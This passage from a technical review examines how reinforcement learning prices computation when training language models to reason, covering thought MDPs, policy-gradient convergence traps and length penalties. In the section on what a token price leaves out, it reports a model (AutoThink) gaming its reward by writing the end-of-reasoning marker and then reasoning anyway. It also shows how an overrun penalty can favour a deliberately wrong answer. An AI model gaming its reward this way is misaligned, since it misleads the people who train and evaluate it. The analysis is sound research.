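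Another baseline, besides STaR, was prompting the untrained model to reason step by step, which produced about 250 to 260 tokens per question. RaM used 35% fewer tokens than this with the smaller model and raised accuracy from 35% to 50%. With the larger model, it used 42% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 56% to 64%. Much of the accuracy gain comes from training on correct reasoning at all, since STaR, which also trains on correct reasoning, reached 47% and 62%.

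The evidence that RaM adapts its reasoning to difficulty is weaker for the larger model. RaM shortened the smaller model's reasoning by 44% on easy questions and 26% on hard ones compared with STaR, but it shortened the larger model's by 31% on both. The larger model still wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones, but by the same proportion as under STaR. On a separate test with unfamiliar questions, the larger model used 28% fewer tokens with RaM than with STaR. Its accuracy was 36% with RaM and 40% with STaR, a difference within the margins of error.

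De Sabbata and colleagues had no optimum to compare with, but their formula implies a limit on how much reasoning can be worthwhile. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the model already gives the correct answer a 20% chance, reasoning can raise the log-probability by at most 1.6. The penalty for writing 16 tokens cancels that gain. The untrained model could answer the easy questions without reasoning, so it probably gave many of the correct answers at least a 20% chance. The trained models still wrote 72 and 89 tokens on these questions.

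Taken literally, the score favours much shorter reasoning than the models produced. De Sabbata and colleagues chose a penalty weight of 0.1 to bring the two parts of the score to a similar size, so they may have scaled the length in a way that the formula omits. If they did not, the training method could explain the gap. It compares four chains of reasoning for each question, and if all four are long, it can reinforce the shortest but gets no evidence that a very short chain would score higher still. Five rounds of training may be too few to close the gap.

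*DeepJEPA* provides less direct evidence because its model uses prediction errors, not reward, to learn when to refine a prediction again. During training, another refinement counts as worthwhile if it reduces the prediction error by more than 0.05%. A small added component learns to predict the probability that another refinement will be worthwhile, and the model refines again whenever that probability exceeds a threshold.

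Across five simulated control tasks, the model averaged between 1.00 and 1.26 passes per prediction. It succeeded more often than any fixed number of passes on four tasks and tied on the fifth. The largest improvement was on a task with three cubes, from 74.0% to 77.3%, or five episodes out of 150. Success rates varied by several percentage points between training runs, and the researchers picked the best of five thresholds for each task using the same test episodes. On the four tasks with published results for every threshold, the average success rate across thresholds is within about a point of the best fixed number, sometimes above and sometimes below. The experiment therefore shows that a single pass is usually enough, but gives little evidence that the learned rule improves success.

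The rule does add extra passes at sensible times. In a task where the agent pushes an object, the share of predictions with more than one pass rose from 1.2% just before contact to 9.0% at contact, although training included no information about contact.

*DeepJEPA* also derives an exact condition under which another pass wastes computation in a given planning round. In most of the tasks, the planner scores 300 candidate plans, keeps the best 30 and generates the next batch from them. If another pass changes every candidate's score by less than half the gap between the 30th and 31st scores, the planner keeps the same 30 plans and the next batch is unchanged.

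## What networks and gradient training may fail to reach

The first objection to the strong claim was that a network may be unable to represent the best metalevel policy, or that training may fail to find it. What a network can represent is also relevant to the more basic question of why it should gain anything from thinking at all.

### Why an unrestricted policy never thinks

*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (Hanna and Corrado, 2025) approaches this question with a model called the thought MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which an agent observes the state of the world, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A thought MDP adds a thought state, such as the reasoning a language model has written so far. At each step the policy looks at both states and chooses either an action in the world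 or a thinking step, which changes only the thought state. Hanna and Corrado assume that:

- A given thinking step always changes the thought state in the same way, just as adding a given word to a given text always produces the same text.
- Rewards are never negative, and the agent can reach a positive reward from every state.
- Every step, whether in thought or in the world, multiplies the value of all later rewards by a discount factor γ, which is less than 1.

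The discount replaces an explicit penalty for computation. If γ is 0.9, taking two thinking steps before collecting a reward of 1 reduces its value to 0.81.

Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal policy in a thought MDP never thinks (Proposition 4). Suppose an optimal policy does think when the world is in state s and the thought state is τ. It can't think forever, because it would earn nothing while a positive reward was within reach. So after some number k of thinking steps, it reaches a thought state τ′ and acts. The world hasn't changed in the meantime, so the policy's value at τ is γ^k times its value at τ′. A policy that acts immediately at τ, behaving exactly as the original would from τ′, collects the same rewards k steps sooner. It is therefore worth more, so the original policy was not optimal.

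The proof assumes that the policy can be any rule. To act at τ as it would have acted at τ′, the policy must already contain the result of the thinking. An unrestricted policy can contain it, because thinking adds no information from the environment, and s and τ already determine its outcome. The lookup table for noughts and crosses is such a policy. Within this model, thinking is worthwhile only because networks are limited. For example, no network can store the best move for every chess position, so its move after thinking may be better than its move before.

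This is consistent with the two-option example, in which the best policy takes 3.6 samples on average. The agent there knows nothing about the second option except its simulation results, so each result gives it new information. If the second option were a chess move, the position on the board would already determine how good the move is, and the agent could see the board. An unrestricted policy would go straight from the position to the right choice and earn 0.583 without taking a sample, compared with 0.532 for the best sampling rule. Hay and colleagues' model includes the agent's limits in its probabilities, whereas in a thought MDP the limits have to come from the policy class.

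Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a corridor of ten squares that has a goal at the right-hand end. The initial policy walks away from the goal in one of two thought states and towards it in the other. They improve the policy by policy iteration, which works out the value of every choice in every state under the current policy and then switches each state to its best choice. After one round, an agent in the bad thought state switches to the good one and then walks to the goal. After four rounds it does this only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it never thinks, because it walks right in both thought states. A network without room to store the best move for every state could not complete this sequence, and would do best to keep thinking in some states.

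The same limits apply to the decision to stop thinking. If a model's weights cannot store the best answer to every problem, there is no reason to expect them to store the exact value of thinking longer about each one.

### When more thinking makes the answer worse

An ideal agent never loses by thinking if the thinking is free. In Hay and colleagues' model, μᵢ(s) is the average utility of option i given the results so far. Before a computation, the agent doesn't know what its next estimate will be, but the average of the possible next estimates equals the current one. If it intended to take the current best option whatever the result, it would expect exactly what it expects now. Choosing after it has seen the result can only be better:

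E[maxᵢ μᵢ(S₁)] ≥ maxᵢ E[μᵢ(S₁)] = maxᵢ μᵢ(s)

The VOC before cost is therefore never negative, and the most that a useless computation can lose is its price.

A network gives no such guarantee. The reasoning it writes changes its answer, and the change may be for the worse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, express the difference in two formulas. Let a₀ be the action the agent would take now, a₁ the action it would take after more computation, and V the value of an action. An agent that can disregard the result of a computation gains

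E[max(V(a₁), V(a₀))] − V(a₀)

which is never negative. An agent that has to act on the result gains

E[V(a₁)] − V(a₀)

which can be. For example, suppose a model is right at once on 70 problems out of 100. Further reasoning corrects 10 of its 30 errors but spoils 15 of its right answers. If the later answer counts, it gets 65 right, so the VOC before cost is −0.05. If it could tell which of its two answers was better, it would get 80 right, and the VOC before cost would be +0.10.

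Li and colleagues found that extra computation raised success on some tasks and lowered it on others. They gave language-model agents six kinds of task and the option of extra computation at each step, such as simulating the results of several candidate actions. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several pieces of evidence, using the extra computation at every step raised one small model's success rate from 49% to 97%. On Plancraft, a planning task, the same model's success rate was 29.8% with no extra computation and 16.3% with a method that used a fixed amount of it. On FEVER, which asks whether claims are true, a method that computed more when the model's proposed actions disagreed used 16 times as many tokens as no extra computation and lowered the success rate from 37.0% to 32.2%.

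Their explanation is that a model can be uncertain for two reasons. It may have several workable options, and comparing them helps. Or it may lack the evidence it needs, and then the simulations start from the same misleading context and add to the error. Common measures of uncertainty are high in both cases, including token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For the same model, entropy had a correlation of +0.32 with the benefit of computing on programming tasks and −0.33 on HotpotQA. On FEVER, the correlation was −0.16 for a Phi model and +0.43 for a Llama model. Two states can therefore have the same uncertainty but VOCs of opposite sign, so a policy class that uses only uncertainty to decide when to stop cannot contain the best policy for all these tasks.

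Li and colleagues also built their own stopping rule. For each combination of task and model, they ran the agent from the same state with and without the extra computation, then fitted the rule to predict from several features which would do better. It had the highest success rate of the methods compared in 16 of 18 combinations. When they reversed the signs of its weights, success on HotpotQA fell from 95% to 58%. On Plancraft, the rule reached only 23.3% with the small model, which is worse than never using the extra computation. Their comparison left out stopping rules trained end to end by reinforcement learning.

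The training signal remains linked to the VOC even when the VOC is negative before cost. A Q-value averages over whatever the network does after it continues, including replacing a right answer with a wrong one, so the Q-value of continuing minus the Q-value of stopping still measures what the thinking is worth to that network. Reward training can in principle teach a model to stop before its reasoning does harm, even with no penalty on tokens. Estimates based on the ideal agent are less reliable. The formula that Callaway and colleagues fitted adds up gains that cannot be negative for an ideal agent, so with computation cost set to zero it could never give a harmful computation a negative value.

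### The two-step trap

Even if the network can represent the best policy, training can fail to find it, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent can take at most two thinking steps before it answers a question. It answers correctly with probability 0.5 after zero or one step and 0.8 after two, perhaps because the first step produces an intermediate result that is useful only in the second. Each step has a computation cost of 0.1.

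| Thinking steps | Accuracy | Net reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Taking both steps is best, so the first step has a VOC of 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1. Its myopic value is −0.1, so an agent following the myopic rule never takes it.

As in the two-option example, the training signal depends on what the current policy would do next. Let q be the probability that this policy takes the first step, and p the probability that it then takes the second. An agent that has taken the first step can expect a further 0.5 if it stops and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes on, which averages 0.5 + 0.2p. Subtracting the price of the first step and the 0.5 available from answering at once leaves

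value of the first step under the current policy = 0.2p − 0.1

This is negative until p passes 0.5, so training discourages the first step while the second is unlikely to follow. Training also encourages the second step, which always gains 0.2 over stopping, but it can do so only in attempts that took the first.

The outcome depends on which change is faster. Let x be the log-odds of the first step, log(q/(1 − q)), and z the log-odds of the second. By the formula derived earlier for a choice between continuing and stopping, the average updates are proportional to

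change in x: q(1 − q) × (0.2p − 0.1)

change in z: q × p(1 − p) × 0.2

The extra q in the second line is the probability of reaching the second choice. Dividing the first line by the second cancels q, apart from the factor 1 − q, which is close to 1 when first steps are rare. A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dx/dp = (p − ½) / (p²(1 − p)²)

The right-hand side is half the derivative of 1/(p(1 − p)), and that expression equals 4 when p is ½. Adding up the changes from the starting value of p to ½ shows that the log-odds of the first step fall by

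½ × (1/(p(1 − p)) − 4)

before they begin to recover.

| Starting value of p | Fall in log-odds of the first step | Its odds are divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 35 |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 48.5 | 10^21 |

An agent that starts with p = 0.2 does not get stuck. Its first steps become three times rarer, then recover, and are back at their original odds when p reaches 0.8. If p and q both start at 0.01, q would have to fall to about 10^−23 before it began to rise. Training with exact gradients would still reach that point eventually, because exact gradients reflect probabilities of any size. But real training estimates its gradients from sampled attempts. Long before q fell that far, even a trillion attempts would include no first steps, so p would stop changing and the policy would settle on answering at once, for a net reward of 0.5.

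Starting with more frequent first steps doesn't help much. If q begins at 0.5 and p at 0.01, q still has to fall to about 2 × 10^−21. Expected net reward rises from 0.45 to 0.50 as q falls, so the learning curve looks like successful training that has levelled off.

Policy iteration escapes this trap in two rounds, even from a policy that never thinks. The first round changes the policy so that an agent that has taken the first thinking step also takes the second. The next round adds the first step, which is now worthwhile because the second will follow. This works because policy iteration improves the choice in every state, however rarely the agent reaches it.

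### What the theory of policy gradients guarantees

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient training converges in the limit to the best policy for a tabular softmax policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every choice in every state. The agent in the trap has this kind of policy. The proof assumes exact gradients, small updates and training episodes that sometimes start in each possible state. The last condition fails in the trap because every attempt starts before the first step. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether training still converges to the best policy in such cases. In the trap it does, but it takes an astronomical number of updates if p starts at 0.01, so a guarantee about the limit may be of little practical use.

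The condition on starting states also suggests a remedy, which is to begin some training attempts after the first step, for instance by having the designer supply the intermediate result. If half of the attempts begin there, the agent learns the second step at a rate that hardly depends on q. With p and q both starting at 0.01, q falls only to about 0.007 before p passes 0.5. However, the designer must know which intermediate results are useful, and on hard problems that knowledge may be most of what the agent has to learn.

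Another remedy is to replace the update with the natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001. It rescales each update according to how strongly the weights affect the policy's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues show that, for a tabular softmax policy, the update at a state is then no longer multiplied by how often the agent reaches that state. In the trap with p = 0.01, the odds of a first step fall by a factor of 5 instead of 10^21. They also prove that the natural gradient comes within ε of the best value after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is 200,000 updates.

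This bound assumes that the training algorithm has the exact advantage of every choice. In practice it must estimate advantages from attempts, which give little information about states the agent seldom reaches. Agarwal and colleagues' results for limited policy classes account for this difficulty. Their bound on the natural gradient's shortfall includes the network's approximation error multiplied by the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training starts from it, and more training doesn't remove this term. A network may estimate the value of thinking accurately in states familiar from training and badly in those that only longer thinking reaches, a problem they describe as distribution shift.

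Starting from a policy that gives every choice the same probability avoids the two-step trap, because p then starts at 0.5. For a single decision among K options, *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that such a start brings the policy within 5K²/t of the best after t updates. It also shows that less balanced starts can do worse. In an example with three options, a policy that starts with a probability of 0.05 on the best option quickly approaches the optimum. When the policy instead starts with 0.01 on the best option and 0.05 on another option, the probability of the best option declines at first.

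With longer sequences of decisions, training can fail even when it starts with equal probabilities for every choice. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs a problem with at most three choices in each state, where the number of updates needed grows faster than exponentially with the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. This happens even though training uses exact gradients and starts episodes from every state equally often.

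The states in this problem form a chain, and the delay comes from repeating the two-step trap along it. The best choice in each state is better than the alternatives only if the agent also chooses well further along, so its probability keeps falling until the agent has nearly learned the state two places closer to the end. Each such delay is at least the previous one raised to the power 1.5, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the state two places back takes at least about 32,000, the state two places before that 5.6 million, and the next in the sequence 13 billion. By then, the agent almost never makes the best choice in the states it has yet to learn.

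That problem was designed to be as hard as possible, and an ordinary reasoning task may be much easier. A simpler example from Agarwal and colleagues is closer to a long derivation. An agent must choose correctly among four options in each of H consecutive states, and it is rewarded only at the end of the chain. If it chooses correctly less than a quarter of the time in every state, the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4) for long chains, or about 10^−119 for H = 1,000. Sampled attempts would essentially never succeed, so the estimated gradient would be zero.

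*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) changes the training update to deal with such failures. It considers policies that almost always choose the same inferior option. Ordinary training can take exponentially long to escape, and may at first make the best option even less likely. Mei and Osband's method weights each update by the choice's advantage multiplied by its surprisal, a measure of how unlikely the choice was, so a rare choice that did badly has little effect. In the two-step trap, this should weaken the pressure against a rare first step. They prove that the method converges to the best policy when every state has its own adjustable numbers. They also give a counterexample showing where the theory stops applying, but in an image-classification test with a neural network, the method still recovered from bad starting policies faster than ordinary training.

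### Thinking has to help already

Hanna and Corrado's Theorem 5 gives a necessary condition for thinking to emerge. If the current policy acts immediately in some state and a round of policy iteration changes this to a thinking step, the current policy must already be worth more after that step than before it. This is because policy iteration selects the thinking step only if γ times the value at the new thought state exceeds the value of every available action, including the one the current policy takes. With γ = 0.9, the current policy has to be worth at least 11% more after the thinking step. When each step has a fixed penalty instead, the improvement has to exceed the penalty, which in the two-step trap means that 0.2p must exceed 0.1.

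A corollary extends this to several thinking steps. If one round of policy iteration adds two in a row, each must improve the current policy. In the trap, the first step leaves accuracy at 0.5, so an agent that never thinks can't acquire both steps in one round. Training can select useful thinking already in the initial policy, but it has difficulty combining steps that are useless alone.

Hanna and Corrado tested whether language models meet the condition. They asked 11 open models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, to add five four-digit numbers. In one version of the test the model had to give the total immediately. In the other, the prompt already contained the partial sums, so that only the last addition remained. Every model did better with the partial sums:

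| Model | Immediate answer | With partial sums |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.2% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 5.1% | 96.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Tulu 2, 7 billion | 0.3% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 4.9% | 91.5% |

These results satisfy the condition in Theorem 5 by a wide margin. But the researchers wrote the partial sums themselves and made sure they were correct, so the test measures how well a model answers from a good thought state. It doesn't measure how often the model would reach that state unaided.

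Another of their results covers problems with a goal and an agent with two thought states. Thinking makes the goal easier to find, by a standard measure of difficulty, if the probability of taking the useful thinking step, multiplied by the probability of success after it, exceeds the probability of success without it. The larger Qwen model succeeds 5.1% of the time without correct partial sums and 96.1% of the time with them, so it would have to produce them in more than about 5.3% of its attempts to meet this condition. Models trained on a lot of worked arithmetic probably do so much more often.

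### The reply from pretraining

The obvious reply to the two-step trap is that pretraining supplies a good starting policy. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict a huge amount of human-written text, much of which shows people working through problems step by step. If a model began the trap with p = 0.6, the first step would be worth 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.02, and training would reinforce both steps from the start.

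Hanna and Corrado built a small world to test the idea without language. An agent moves around a grid of 25 squares and can output the letters A and B, which have no effect on the world. They first trained it to imitate a player who walked to the bottom right corner after outputting A and to the top left corner after outputting B. Then they used a policy-gradient method to train it to visit the bottom right corner and then the top left, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

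The pretrained agent that could output letters learned much faster than the others. A pretrained agent without letters also made progress, but slowly. Its first few moves could substitute for a letter, because after moving down two or three times it tended to keep going to the bottom right. Agents without pretraining learned nothing, with or without letters.

The successful agent also learned to think less, with letters falling from about 30% of its steps to about 15%. Hanna and Corrado put the best amount for this agent at two letters in a 14-step episode, or about 14%. One trained agent they examined used exactly two, outputting A before walking to the first corner and B before walking to the second. The successful agent never reached the thought-free policy that Proposition 4 identifies as optimal. These results support the reply, but only for a task that the researchers designed to combine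 two skills the agent already had.

On harder problems, the starting policy may produce useful thinking too rarely for sampling to find it. Many current methods sample a group of attempts at each problem and compare them with one another. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) points out that if every attempt in a group fails, the problem contributes nothing to that update. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 8 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success, and a group of 64 has about a 73% chance. The paper recommends estimating the success rate on the hardest problems beforehand and choosing the group size accordingly.

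With a computation penalty, failed attempts have different net rewards because some used more computation than others, so a group of failures does contribute to the update, by favouring the shortest failure. On problems the model can't yet solve, training therefore discourages the longer reasoning that might have led to a solution, just as it discourages the first step in the trap. Larger groups help because they are more likely to include a success that outweighs this effect.

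Starting with a policy that often finds the best response doesn't guarantee that ordinary gradient training will work well. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's whole response as a single choice. It measures a model's coverage by the average number of responses one has to sample to see an optimal one. In Theorem 2.1, the starting model produces an optimal response at least one time in six, so sampling 25 responses and keeping the best would find one about 99% of the time. The theorem shows that in some such cases REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, makes optimal responses exponentially rare before it recovers.

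This happens even with exact gradients and while the expected reward keeps rising, because training moves probability to responses that are good but not the best. The number of updates required to stay within ε of the best reward grows exponentially with 1/√ε. Subtracting a penalty for departing from the pretrained model is a common safeguard, but it doesn't prevent the problem. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve much, and a weak penalty takes effect only after the optimal responses have almost disappeared.

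Huang and colleagues show that the safeguard works if the designer starts by measuring departure from the pretrained model, then periodically replaces this reference with the latest version of the model. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, which keeps the model close to a policy that still produces optimal responses, and the small improvements add up. If every stage comes close enough to its target, the model remains at least half as likely as the pretrained one to produce an optimal response on most problems. Its shortfall after T stages is at most log(2C)/(ηT), where C is the starting model's coverage and η is larger for weaker penalties. With C = 6 and η = 1, the shortfall is below 0.1 after 25 stages.

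They prove that the whole procedure is efficient for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO, two methods widely used to train language models. The proof covers models in which training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features and the reward depends linearly on those same features. It doesn't cover training a full network, which also changes the features.

The result also implies that pretraining would have to make optimal responses reasonably likely. When the reward is net reward, an optimal response has the best balance of accuracy and length, so a correct answer after needlessly long reasoning doesn't count. A pretrained model might solve a problem half the time with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, but produce the 200-token solution only once in a million attempts. Its coverage of correct answers would be 2, but its coverage of optimal responses would be a million, and the number of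 updates in Huang and colleagues' guarantee grows in proportion to this second figure.

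## When the price of computation is wrong

A system can follow the best policy for its training reward and still think the wrong amount, because the designer sets the price of computation and may set it wrong. The true cost of a computation is the time, energy and money it takes from the system's users, measured on the same scale as the reward. Premise 5 requires the price to match this true cost.

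### Too high and too low

Suppose the true cost of each sample in the two-option example is 0.005. The table shows what an agent earns at that cost if training found the best policy for a different cost.

| Price in training | Best policy at that price | Average samples | Net reward at the true cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Guess at once | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.02 | Take one sample | 1 | 0.523 |
| 0.005 | Stop at a difference of 2 | 3.6 | 0.532 |
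| 0.00125 | Stop at a difference of 5 | 14.1 | 0.508 |
| 0.0005 | Stop at a difference of 6 | 17.4 | 0.494 |
| 0.00005 | Stop at a difference of 10 | 29.9 | 0.433 |

Training with a computation cost four times too high lowers net reward by 0.009, while training with one four times too low lowers it by 0.024. At a tenth of the true cost, the agent picks the right option 98% of the time but gets less net reward than it would by guessing.

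Pricing too low is the more dangerous mistake in general. Let c′ be the price in training and c the true cost. Suppose the best policy at price c′ improves the expected quality of the choice by G and uses N computations on average. It can't do worse at its own price than stopping at once, so G is at least c′N. Its gain at the true cost is therefore

G − cN ≥ (c′ − c)N

If c′ is higher than c, the right-hand side can't be negative, so the policy never does worse than not thinking at all. There is no such guarantee if c′ is lower than c, but Hay and colleagues' limit on N caps the loss at the value of perfect information times (c/c′ − 1). This bound grows without limit as c′ approaches zero.

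*Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) describes training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 for each token. This price is very high, since a 20-token sentence has to raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points to be worth writing. After 50 training steps, the model's answers to grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K set had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Net reward rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209, so training did what the reward specified, though the paper treats the result as evidence that length penalties are not enough. The model cut too much even at this price only on MultiArith, an easier set, where its net reward fell from 0.772 to 0.751.

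Researchers choose very different prices. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and charged at most 0.0000001 per token. That maximum is 50,000 times smaller than the 0.005 charged for a model of similar size with the same reward for a correct answer. The two models' running costs don't differ enough to explain the gap.

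The true cost of a token, relative to the value of a correct answer, also depends on what that answer is worth to the user. Suppose a million tokens cost $10. Each token then costs 0.0001 of the answer's value for a user to whom it is worth 10 cents, but only 0.000001 for a user to whom it is worth $10. A model trained at one price can't suit both users unless it learns to adjust to how much the answer is worth.

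### What a token price leaves out

Designers penalize tokens because they are easy to count, but some tokens take more computation than others. In most language models, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so tokens late in a long chain of reasoning take more work. Computation per token also depends on the architecture. *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small model that passes every token through its layers twice, so a per-token penalty copied from an ordinary model with the same layers would be about half of what it should be. Delay does separate harm, which may be close to zero for a job that runs overnight and high in a live conversation.

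A policy trained on reward also has an incentive to move its thinking to wherever it is penalised least. In *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking*, Gan, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in models that can either reason first or answer directly. A common training method gives more reward for a correct direct answer than for a correct answer that follows reasoning. The training code counts a response as a direct answer if it opens with the marker that ends reasoning.

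AutoThink, a model trained in this way, learned to write the marker, which earned it the bonus for not thinking, and then reason anyway. After its first stage of training, its "direct" answers to problems from the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, averaged 10,845 tokens, compared with 11,976 for its answers after open reasoning, a reduction of less than 10%. In one example, the model wrote the marker, worked through the problem with interjections such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", then wrote the marker again before answering.

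Gan and colleagues' remedy is a separate limit on the length of direct answers for each question. The limit is twice the average length of the solutions the model writes out after reasoning openly about that question. A direct answer over the limit scores −2, even if it is correct. On the same competition, a model trained with this rule answered directly only 1.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for AutoThink, and its direct answers averaged 995 tokens. Few of these problems seem to be solvable without reasoning.

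Tool calls create the same incentive. If training penalizes tokens but not calls to a search engine or another model, it favors any call that saves even a few tokens, however much computation the call uses. Gan and colleagues' evidence covers only longer answers.

### Prices nobody set

A training method can penalize computation without an explicit penalty. The simplest case is discounting, which Hanna and Corrado's model uses in place of a penalty. If each token multiplies the value of later rewards by 0.9999, the implicit penalty for one more token is 0.0001 times the reward the model can still expect. That is 0.00009 per token for a problem the model will solve with probability 0.9, and 0.000002 for one it will solve with probability 0.02.

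A limit on length also puts a price on computation. The price is zero up to the limit, but an attempt that runs past it is cut off before it finishes, so the model loses the whole value of the answer. Although Gan and colleagues set no length penalty on open reasoning, the average length of such answers on the 2024 AIME fell from 16,865 tokens to 8,633. Training stopped all attempts at about 16,000 tokens, which probably explains part of the fall.

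Some designers penalize exceeding the maximum length more than giving a wrong answer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) scores an overrun −1 because about 10% of the model's outputs were repeating themselves at great length. This penalty can also discourage useful reasoning. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and a model close to the limit has a 40% chance of finishing correctly and a 60% chance of running over. Continuing has an expected score of 0.4 if an overrun scores 0, but 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 if it scores −1, so the model then does better to give a wrong answer on purpose.

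The least visible price on computation comes from how GRPO calculates its updates. GRPO samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt an advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then divides each attempt's update by the number of tokens in the attempt. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this division by length penalises long wrong attempts less per token than short ones. If two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −1, training pushes down each token with a weight of 0.002 in a 500-token attempt, but only 0.0002 in a 5,000-token attempt. Among correct attempts with the same advantage, training reinforces each token more strongly in the shorter ones.

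Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Under GRPO, the model's outputs kept getting longer even when its reward improved only slowly. When they removed both divisions, length stopped growing out of control, and wrong answers became much shorter at similar accuracy. So some of the growth in length that researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning was a side effect of the update rule. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it.

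Later work supports this account. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect attempts wrote longer outputs than one trained on correct attempts alone. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) finds that dividing by the standard deviation also lengthens outputs early in training. The effect came entirely from below-average attempts and disappeared when the model learned only from above-average ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still lists both divisions among the faults to fix.

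Dividing by the standard deviation can also erase the price that the designer did set. Suppose every attempt in a group is correct, so that attempt i, with tᵢ tokens, earns 1 − c·tᵢ. The group's average reward is 1 − c·t̄, where t̄ is the average length, and the standard deviation of the rewards is c times the standard deviation of the lengths. The advantage is then

(t̄ − tᵢ) / (standard deviation of the lengths)

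When every attempt at a problem succeeds, the price c cancels, so training shortens the model's answers just as strongly however small c is. The same happens when every attempt fails, if failures are also penalized for their tokens. The size of c matters only in groups that contain both successes and failures.

This may explain why Xiang and colleagues' model used about half as many tokens after 100 training steps, on both easy and hard problem sets. Their price for computation was so low that even an attempt of 16,384 tokens, the longest they allowed, lost less than 0.002 in reward. A model that responded to that price alone would hardly change. They trained with GRPO, and if their code included the usual division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, most of the pressure to use fewer tokens came from groups in which all attempts succeeded or all failed.

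### Charging only correct answers

Many length penalties apply only to correct answers, so that a failed attempt at a hard problem doesn't lose further reward for its length. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, analyse the common version, in which a correct answer of t tokens earns 1 − γt and a wrong answer earns 0. (Here γ is a price per token, not a discount factor.) If p(t) is the chance of being right after t tokens, training maximises

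p(t)(1 − γt)

One more token is worthwhile when it raises p by more than γp(t)/(1 − γt). When γt is small, this is close to γp(t), so the effective price is roughly the nominal price multiplied by the chance of success. This effective price is about 45 times as high for a problem that the model solves 90% of the time as for one that it solves 2% of the time.

The formula also goes wrong when t is larger than 1/γ. With γ = 0.0001, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens scores −0.2 and a wrong answer of the same length scores 0, so training favours the wrong answer. A uniform penalty per token can make a long attempt not worth starting, but it never ranks a wrong answer above a correct one of equal length. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes how a high penalty reduces accuracy even before t reaches 1/γ. The reward for long correct answers falls towards zero, the model produces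 fewer of them, and accuracy collapses once its answers are too short.

Peng and colleagues blame a different mechanism, which they call dilution. They argue that wrong attempts lower the average length against which training judges the correct ones. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, each with 4,000 tokens, and γ is 0.0001. Each correct attempt earns 0.6 and the group average is 0.15, so its advantage is 0.45, compared with 0.75 without the penalty. But subtracting an average from every attempt's reward doesn't change the expected update, as the policy-gradient formula shows. The advantage is smaller because the reward itself makes a correct answer worth only 0.6 more than a wrong one, instead of 1.

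### Charging less for hard problems

Other designs lower the price on hard problems openly. They estimate difficulty by the solve rate, the share of the model's sampled attempts at a problem that are correct:

- Xiang and colleagues multiply the charge for each token by the solve rate, with a small minimum for problems that the model never solves. On average this gives nearly the same incentive as charging only correct answers.
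- Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, penalise only attempts that come close to the maximum length. They multiply the penalty by the solve rate if the attempt is correct and apply it in full if it is wrong.
- The *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* team gives each problem a budget equal to the median length of earlier correct attempts. The penalty grows with the excess over this budget and with the solve rate. Training alternates between phases with and without the penalty.

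*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses length instead of the solve rate to judge difficulty. It sets the target at the median length of the correct attempts in the current group and penalizes longer attempts according to the percentage by which they exceed it. An extra token therefore adds a tenth as much to the penalty when the target is 5,000 tokens as when it is 500. The target falls as the model's answers get shorter, so the pressure to shorten them continues, whereas Nanbeige's budgets stay fixed.

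Two example problems show how these designs affect the allocation of thinking. Suppose 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of solving problem A from 0.90 to 0.95, and the chance of solving problem B from 0.02 to 0.03. The table gives the change in training reward from using those tokens. The figures for the rule that penalizes tokens only in correct answers are for a model that has already written 1,000 tokens.

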